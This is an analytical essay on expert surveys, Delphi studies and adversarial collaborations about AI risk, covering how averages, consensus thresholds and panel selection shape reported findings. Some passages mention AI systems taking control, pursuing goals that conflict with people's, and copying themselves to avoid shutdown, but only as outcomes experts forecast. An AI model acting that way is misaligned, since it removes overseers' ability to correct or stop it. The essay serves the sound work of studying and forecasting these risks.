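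Selection probably affects dates as well. The median Summit attendee expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. Two or three months later, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2050. Differences in definition don't seem to explain the gap, because the Summit's definition covered physical work, which some attendees said had made their dates later, and the panel's did not. The panel's date also assumed that AGI would arrive this century, which would tend to make it earlier.

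The attendees agreed most strongly that people tackling existential risks should put more effort into work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On this question, 73% chose more or much more effort. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent figures who promoted work on this risk, and then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

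The organizers accepted that the attendees were a selected group, but thought the memos had mattered less than the critic suggested. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda, though they didn't have complete data. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a simple test of the objection about the memos, but it wouldn't address the objection about invitations, which is harder to answer. Supporters of a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, for instance, might have divided the money quite differently.

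### An average that conceals two budgets

The same attendees rated whether work on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, should get more or fewer resources. The average was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). A funder who saw only this figure would probably keep the budget the same or cut it slightly.

The average combined two opposite views. Attendees who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer. For example, two equal groups averaging +0.30 and −0.58 would have a combined average of −0.14, which suggests a small cut that neither group advised.

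This is the clearest case in the four surveys of an average hiding a disagreement that could change how money is spent. Neither the average score nor the median date of 2033 shows that uncertainty about the timeline could matter to a funder's decision. The disagreement also suggests a better question for the funder, which is whether AGI is likely to arrive by about 2032.

The result is still tentative, because only 59 people answered and many of their dates were close to the dividing line. People with short timelines may also differ in other ways, such as how well they think alignment research is going. Only a survey designed to explain the disagreement could show whether changing their timelines would change their budgets.

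The question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one risk means less for another, while others may have wanted funding for every risk to grow. Someone in the second group could answer "more" for misaligned AI and still rank it last. Asking attendees to divide $100 million among the risks would have avoided this problem and shown the funder how large a change each person wanted.

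### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The latest surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are more useful for decisions because the experts forecast each outcome under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in two reports. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers dangers and is based on a survey from May and June 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits and is based on a survey from June and July.

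| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel expects rapid progress to bring both more danger and more benefit, which may partly explain why AI researchers were split over pace in 2023. Two people could agree on every number in the table, yet one could want faster progress because of the benefits in the last two rows and the other slower progress because of the dangers in the first two. More forecasting wouldn't settle that dispute. The forecasts also don't show what would happen if a government slowed AI down, since a world with slow progress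 might differ from one with rapid progress in many other ways.

In their written reasons, the experts generally agreed that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. This disagreement matters to governments because a government that expects such a warning, and expects to act on it, has less reason to adopt strict rules now.

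The panel's catastrophe forecasts are far below the Summit's 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert, without any assumption about the pace of progress, put the chance at 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with the 25% chance of human extinction given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel and the Summit attendees were forecasting different events, since only the Summit's question would count AI systems taking permanent control without killing many people. Differences in who took part probably explain much of the remaining difference.

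Experts on the panel also disagree widely with one another. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in at least half of the revenue from new US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected a tenth or less. Their professions explain little of this disagreement, so a funder who wanted to hear both sides couldn't rely on inviting one economist and one computer scientist.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. These experts agree more than they did, but the category is so broad that it would be hard to base a policy on it.

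Todd, who is also on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. Fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected AI to master the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, but by September 2026 it was scoring 94%. Todd found that over about 18 months, AI experts expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies expected only slightly too much. This conclusion suits Todd, who has long argued that AGI may come soon, but the FrontierMath scores are easy to check. The scores also make it harder to dismiss company heads' forecasts of AI progress as advertising, although their forecasts of risk need separate evidence.

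### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute asked experts on the LEAP panel what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid progress as the best description of what had happened in AI. Their answer was 23%, but the panel's first report presented this as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out why the figure is a predicted vote share and not a probability.

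Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 95% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%. A second expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 70% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Both would therefore answer about 23%, though the second thinks rapid progress is three times as likely.

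The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed out the problem, but it can't recover the probabilities, because nobody asked the experts for them. Some experts may also have misread the long question and given a probability anyway, in which case the 23% mixes two kinds of answer. A company or government preparing for rapid progress would need the probability and should probably ignore the 23%.

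The exact wording also matters for a more recent forecast. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. A developer worried about losing customers abroad would have been planning for this kind of order, which the forecast didn't cover.

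### Which options the agreed answers rule out

A survey answer can rule out an option only if the decision-maker accepts the experts' judgment, since most experts may be wrong or may not share the decision-maker's goals. Even then, some of the most popular answers rule out very few options.

| Agreed answer | Option it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 82% of researchers in 2023 thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals | Relying on developers to foresee everything a system might do | Whether to test systems more, monitor them in use or restrict them |
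| 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern | None | Every policy on false information, including leaving it to the companies |
| Over 65% in the London survey wanted limits on the text and images that companies use for training | Letting companies train on anything public | Whether companies need permission or must only let creators opt out |
| 73% at the Summit wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover | Keeping or cutting its current share of effort | How much to add, and what to cut |
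| The panel's median chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 was 62% | Having no emergency plan | Which emergencies to prepare for first |

The answers about training data and human takeover rule out the most possibilities, probably because the questions gave respondents specific options to choose from. More surveys could do this. By contrast, the exact probability of a major harmful event hardly matters to a government deciding whether to have an emergency plan. A plan costs little compared with a $100 billion loss, so it would be worth having whether the probability is 20% or 62%.

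Agreement that a problem is important doesn't settle how much money it should get. In 2023, 54% of surveyed researchers called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. These answers are consistent if respondents expect a very hard problem to yield little progress per dollar, or expect the work to be easier once more advanced systems exist.

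The Summit survey shows a similar difficulty in interpreting the broad support for AI safety research. Attendees could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance were among the most popular, while only 15% named technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Few groups care more about AI safety than these attendees, but a foundation that responded to the 70% figure by funding only technical research would be funding a field that most of them didn't name.

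The 2023 question about the pace of AI progress is best known for dividing researchers, but their answers also showed some agreement. Only 5% said that much slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 16% chose much faster. About 80% preferred the current speed or somewhat faster or slower. For anyone willing to defer to these researchers, that counted at the time against both a halt and an all-out race.

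Opinion may have changed since 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers in the 2023 survey chose a speed for all AI progress, so the two results don't directly measure a change in opinion. The new result also combines support for two policies, slowing and stopping, that a government would have to choose between. If 40% wanted to slow down and 15% wanted to stop, a majority would oppose continuing at full speed, but most researchers would not support a halt.

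## How Delphi studies produce agreement

Experts in a Delphi study, unlike most survey respondents, see the group's answers and can revise their own. Their final agreement therefore depends on both what they know and how the organizers run the study.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features: anonymous answers, feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary, such as the median, as the group's answer. These features address three common problems with committees: the people who talk most have too much influence, much of the talk is irrelevant, and members feel pressure to conform.

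### The procedure step by step

The organizers first choose a panel. For their study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues, a team led by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 people from 37 countries through contact lists, referrals, professional networks and an open application form. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), a review of 287 studies, found that diverse panels tend to agree on fewer points than uniform ones. An organizer can therefore get more consensus by inviting people who already think alike.

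The experts then give their first ratings, usually with reasons. Saeri and colleagues collected these in September 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when naming their top concerns. Just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't understand, so the ratings for environmental harm reflect the views of at most 34 people.

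Written reasons can show that experts are answering different questions. One expert discussed a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths as harm, or only those beyond the number that would occur with the realistic alternative, an expensive blood test that insurance might not cover. Two people who agree on every fact could rate this harm very differently because they count different deaths.

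Next, the organizers report the group's answers back to the panel without names. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel the experts' comments, summaries of those comments written by a language model, and charts of the ratings. Choosing what to report gives organizers some power over the result, and *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes critics' concern that researchers can't avoid shaping the panel's opinions this way.

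The experts could revise their ratings in October and again in November, on forms that already contained their earlier answers. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which experts changed their ratings less often when they could see their previous ones. Seeing their earlier answers may have made the experts less likely to drift toward the group, but also less likely to correct mistakes.

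The study ended after the third round, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that more than 70% of Delphi studies don't wait for consensus before stopping. That is probably sensible, because participants who have to continue until they agree may agree just to end the study.

People who leave early can also increase the apparent agreement. Suppose a study requires 90% of ratings to be close to the median, and the ratings of 86 of 100 experts are. The panel has no consensus. If six of the 14 dissenters leave and the organizers count only those who remain, 86 of 94 are close, or 91%, and the panel has a consensus although nobody has changed their mind. Schifano and Niederberger found that among studies whose panels didn't grow, the last round had 19% fewer experts on average than the first.

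Finally, the organizers need a definition of consensus. In the health studies, this was usually a percentage of the panel, most often 70%, 75% or 80%, but the thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. Researchers reported setting the definition in advance in only 36% of the studies. Choosing it after seeing the ratings can greatly change how much agreement they report. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a reporting standard developed through a Delphi study, recommends that researchers disclose their definition of consensus, their stopping rule and, where relevant, how they handled dissent.

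### Learning from the group or drifting toward it

Experts whose ratings converge may have learned from one another, or they may just have moved toward the group's answer. Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. They see that the median is 30, and each moves halfway toward it. Their new estimates are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60. The range has halved, but the median is still 30, so the group's answer is no closer to the truth.

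Convergence is very common. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that a wide spread of first answers usually shrinks with every round. To find out whether the answers also improve, Dalkey's team gave university students questions with known numerical answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, with no change on 80. When accuracy changed, it improved 64% of the time. Groups that answered again without feedback did not improve, so seeing the group's answers helped the students.

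Part of the improvement came from the students who kept their answers, who tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the truth is 100. Two well-informed people say 100 and don't change their answer, while three others say 200, so the average is 160. If those three move to 160, the average falls to 136. It is now closer to the truth, even though the three people were only following the average.

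However, students' distance from the median affected their revisions much more than their distance from the truth did. After feedback, the spread of answers shrank more than the error did, and a given spread went with a larger error than before. Close agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy in a later round than in the first.

Sharing the students' reasons didn't make the group more accurate. This result may not apply to AI risks. Students guessing at almanac facts probably had little to teach one another, but a biologist may know something about weapons that a programmer doesn't.

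Later evidence on Delphi studies is mixed. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that later rounds don't always produce better results than the first ratings. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move toward the group's opinion when more than 75% of the group already shared it. A panel that starts just above that level could end up looking much more united than one that starts just below it, even if its members know no more than the other panel's members.

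Nobody can yet check whether the AI experts' revised ratings are more accurate than their first ones. Saeri and colleagues also report the final ratings without showing how far they moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement already existed in September.

### What a threshold can hide

The figures in Saeri and colleagues' study mark a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. A panel split evenly between 3 and 4 passes this test. But if a regulator plans to intervene at 4 and not at 3, half the panel's ratings support intervention and half don't.

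The study's methods section adds that more than 60% of the experts must choose the median itself, though a supplement gives this figure as 50%. An even split fails under either threshold. The table shows how three panels of 100 experts would do against these conditions, and how many members of each would support a regulator who intervenes at 4 or above.

| Ratings | Within one point of the median | 90% condition alone | With the 60% condition | Support intervention |
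|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 choose 3, 50 choose 4 | 100% | Consensus | No consensus | 50% |
| 38 choose 3, 62 choose 4 | 100% | Consensus | Consensus | 62% |
| 12 choose 3, 88 choose 5 | 88% | No consensus | No consensus | 88% |

The panel that most strongly supports intervention fails both consensus rules, while a panel with 38% opposed passes both. The rules measure how close the ratings are to one another, but the regulator needs to know how many fall on each side of 4. Publishing the number of experts who chose each rating would solve this problem and let readers with different cutoffs use the same results.

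The length of the rating scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all using a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the definition of consensus covered a different number of points on each scale. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that the level of consensus also depends on how researchers define it and whom they put on the panel.

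### How likely the experts thought a catastrophe was

To rate the severity of each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined each level for ten kinds of harm. These are three of them, for the top three levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
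| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

A risk could therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone. The scale describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", though that is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who added up losses over five years would reach that figure at $20 billion a year. One participant thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures alone. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that lasting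 authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

If organizations and governments continue as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. They also estimated the chance if organizations and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Current practices | Pragmatic efforts |
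|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with these efforts, every risk had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

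The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from their figures for each risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If most of the catastrophes the experts had in mind were the same few events, the chance of at least one could be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

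These estimates are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because one tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths. Selection may also matter. Only 20% of the people the team invited directly or through referrals took part, and they may have been unusually worried, especially about the risks they work on.

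### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. The experts considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries.

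Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

That is plausible, but the definition of consensus may explain part of the gap. A median of 5 means that at least half of the panel chose 5, so the panel is close to having 60% choose the median. A median of 3 is possible even when few experts choose 3, for example when 40 choose 2, 20 choose 3 and 40 choose 4. However, if the researchers used only the 90% condition, as their figures suggest, consensus should have been easier to reach in the middle, because 2, 3 and 4 all lie within a point of 3, while only 4 and 5 lie within a point of 5. The gap would then be stronger evidence that experts really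 disagree more about moderate ratings.

A government should look closely at the ratings in the middle. Agreement that the public is highly vulnerable to AI risks is compatible with almost any policy. Agreement that developers bear high responsibility is more useful, since it counts against leaving users to protect themselves. But a legislator writing a liability law also has to decide whether to include the companies that supply computing power and data, and experts disagreed about how responsible those companies are for some risks.

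The experts' top concerns varied widely. Each expert chose three risks, so if they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (tied at 21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity. Experts could choose risks outside their own field, so they may have named dangers they had heard more about.

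On severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and an average hides this. For dangerous capabilities, the average probability was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how much the experts differed. But if all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated it, an interval that wide implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Since nobody can give less than 0%, many of them probably gave much less than the average and a few gave far more. For example, the average would be the same if three quarters of the experts said 8% and the rest said 62%.

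Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, because it depends on value judgments, such as how much to blame a company that contributed only indirectly to a harm. If so, more rounds would probably do little to resolve it. Dalkey noted some evidence that people's answers converge very little when they express personal values.

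The second judgment is less secure, because the researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is clearly a question of values. One expert argued that AI users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers, just as people who commit crimes with knives bear more than the manufacturers. That view is partly moral, but the expert also said that nobody can trace a discriminatory result to a particular choice of training data, a claim that research could test. The experts gave a single rating for all three elements, so we can't tell from the study how much of their disagreement is about values.

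### Ranking dangers without ranking remedies

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how easily people could reduce each risk. They acknowledge that their priorities therefore reflect perceived danger, not costs and benefits. A funder who gave the most money to the most dangerous risks could easily choose badly.

Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on reducing the risk from either weapons and cyberattacks or false information. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for the former and 12.8% for the latter. If the money would cut the first chance by a hundredth of its size and the second by a twentieth, it would lower them by 0.21 and 0.64 percentage points respectively. Spending on false information, the lower-ranked risk, would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by about three times as much. The choice depends as much on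 these fractions, which are invented for this example, as on the study's estimates.

The two scenarios hint at which risks people can reduce. With pragmatic efforts, the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell by more than half, while the chance from weapons and cyberattacks fell by about 43%. Saeri and colleagues warn that higher risks have more room to fall, but the risk from competition started lower and fell further. A likelier explanation is that the pragmatic scenario already assumes less competition, since companies and governments making serious efforts to reduce risks have probably stopped racing quite so hard. A funder can't learn from the drop how to get them to do this.

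Some risks that are hard to reduce still deserve a funder's attention. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk with no effective safeguard may call for a different response, such as restricting AI's use, pausing development or helping society adapt. A government choosing between safeguards and a pause would need to know whether safeguards can work, and experts could disagree about that even if they agreed completely about how dangerous the risk is. The researchers propose another Delphi study to rate the effectiveness of possible measures, and suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi study can't resolve.

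### Using a Delphi study to find disagreement

In 1970, Murray Turoff described a version of the method called the policy Delphi, which aims to bring out opposing positions on a policy and the assumptions behind them. Its organizers choose a varied panel and don't treat consensus as the goal. They may ask separately whether a proposal is desirable and whether it is feasible, since people can agree on the first but disagree on the second.

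*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a policy Delphi to study how Europe should govern AI. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 answered at least one of two rounds in mid-2024. The experts rated how likely and how desirable they found each of several statements about the future.

The clearest tension was between what the experts wanted and what they expected. Most of them (86%) wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought such institutions were likely. They also wanted citizens to have more say in AI policy but doubted that this would happen, and when they had to rank policy priorities, they put citizen participation last. A government may therefore learn little from a consensus that something is desirable about what the experts would give up to get it.

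Some questions produced more useful agreement. Asked what would keep the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, effective as the technology changes, 84% of the experts said it was important to give regulators enough resources to enforce the law. Only 50% said the same of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision before complying fully. An official who can fund only one of these has some reason to choose enforcement.

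The experts were more divided about whether governments should restrict the most capable models. Ten considered severe restrictions on safety grounds desirable, five considered them undesirable, and six were neutral, which Ojanen and colleagues classified as low consensus. They reported a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely" on whether such restrictions were likely, but half of the people in that consensus had chosen "unlikely" and half had chosen the middle of the scale. The study therefore had the same problem with adjacent ratings as the larger one, even though it was designed to reveal disagreement.

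The experts' comments revealed differences that didn't show up in their ratings. Among people who rated AI's overall risk similarly, some were worried about harm to society in the near future and others about threats to humanity's survival. Several wanted Europe to invest more in AI, but for different reasons. One wanted a public research center with €100 billion over ten years because Europe's current investments were too small to succeed. Another preferred a public center because they doubted that European companies would serve citizens any better than American ones. Both could support the same budget this year and then disagree about what the center should do.

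Ojanen and colleagues judge the policy Delphi uniquely suited to a field as uncertain as AI governance. They report that it produced more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected, and that the written comments were valuable on the more controversial questions. Their design may have limited conflict, because few participants had to respond to an opponent's argument. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round, partly because new experts joined in the second, and just 12 people answered both rounds.

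The panel also included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second. That may help explain why 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and why the experts ranked the danger of stifling innovation last among seven emerging issues. The researchers acknowledge that the panel's makeup may have increased its faith in formal regulation. A policy Delphi can reveal only the disagreements among its participants, so its organizers need to recruit people who strongly oppose one another before they write the first question.

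## How to find the questions behind a disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents try to find out why they disagree. It took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study in full, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

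### What makes a question a crux

The larger dispute was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. A smaller question is a crux for someone if they think either a yes or a no is a real possibility, and if their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would differ depending on the answer.

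Many topics that people argue about don't meet the first condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a participant with the alias Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that, by 2030, AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be 3% if both happened.

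Other questions fail the second condition. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters with a growing number of deaths, but the skeptic gave that only about a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags", which are worth watching for but will probably never provide any information.

Two people can disagree strongly about a question that is a crux for neither of them. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median skeptic gave 10%. But in both camps, learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

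### How far an answer would move one person

The institute scores a question by its *expected update*, which is how much the answer would shift someone's forecast on average. The institute calls this "value of information", although it involves no options or payoffs, unlike the quantity decision theorists call by that name. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain the calculation. It starts with a distance between a new probability q and an old one p, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

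distance(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The distance is zero if the forecast doesn't change. If U is the catastrophe and C is the smaller question, then:

expected update = P(C is yes) × distance(P(U | yes), P(U)) + P(C is no) × distance(P(U | no), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that this had happened would raise the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it hadn't would lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the distances of these two estimates from the original are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the expected update is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or 0.0045.

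That number means little until one knows how large it could have been. The most informative question possible is U itself, and its expected update is:

maximum = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For p = 20% the maximum is 0.217, so the question about self-copying scores 2.1% of the maximum. Although this is low, it was a good score by the project's standards. The score is low because someone at 28% or 15.7% is still very unsure whether the catastrophe will happen.

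The percentage also corrects a bias against people with very low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a change from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than a change from 15% to 18%. By distance alone, the second change is nearly nine times as large as the first, but as a percentage of the maximum, the first is about six times as large as the second.

### How much closer an answer would bring two people

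A question can move two people a long way without bringing them together. The *value of discrimination* measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between them. The calculation treats the gap between forecasts a and b as distance(a, b) + distance(b, a), and compares the gap now with the average gap after the answer:

value of discrimination = gap now − [P(yes) × gap after yes + P(no) × gap after no]

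The two people may disagree about P(yes), so the institute pools their views by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing the result by the current gap gives a percentage of the maximum.

In another of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't, but Alice thinks that growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Their gap is now 0.71. If the growth happens, both will put extinction at 90% and the gap will be zero. If it doesn't, they will put extinction at about 0.1% and 0.7%, a gap of 0.005. The pooled chance of growth is 8%, so the average gap afterward is also about 0.005, and answering the question would close 99.3% of the disagreement on average.

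This works because Alice and Bob make such different predictions about growth. If two people give a question the same probability, learning its answer can't bring them closer on average. Each person's possible new forecasts must average out to their current forecast, so the difference between their forecasts must also average out to the current difference.

One of the project's questions comes close to this case. The median participant in each camp saw a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it. A concerned person might start at 25% and drop to 2% after a yes, while a skeptic would stay at 0.1% either way. A yes would shrink the gap between them from 24.9 percentage points to 1.9. But a no would raise the concerned person's estimate to about 26.2%, widening the gap to 26.1 points, so the average gap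 is again 24.9 points. By the institute's measure, the expected gap would grow slightly. A funder who wants to settle a dispute should therefore look for questions on which the two sides make different predictions, and check that both sides would care about the answer.

### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptical camp had nine superforecasters and two AI experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned camp had 11 AI safety and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the camps doesn't show how divided the whole field is.

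The skeptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
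| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4 was released that spring.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each camp described the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one exception. The concerned camp's list of its own best arguments began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which the skeptics left out when they described that camp's arguments. The skeptics' list of their own best arguments began with the argument that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The two camps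 seem to have assumed different default outcomes, and each asked the other to prove an exception.

People who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2026 study, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. All 13 projects were completed, so the figures exclude any that ended early.

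### The best cruxes they found

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. One of the four was whether METR or a similar group will find dangerous capabilities by 2030. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely. The median skeptic thought it 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

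This was the best question for bringing the camps together. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap by an average of 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5, or about 5%. Over the eight weeks of the project, the gap between the camps' medians fell by about 5 points, roughly four times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the first figure is an average over possible changes and the second is a change that happened. But it suggests that people's estimates respond to many things that no single question captures.

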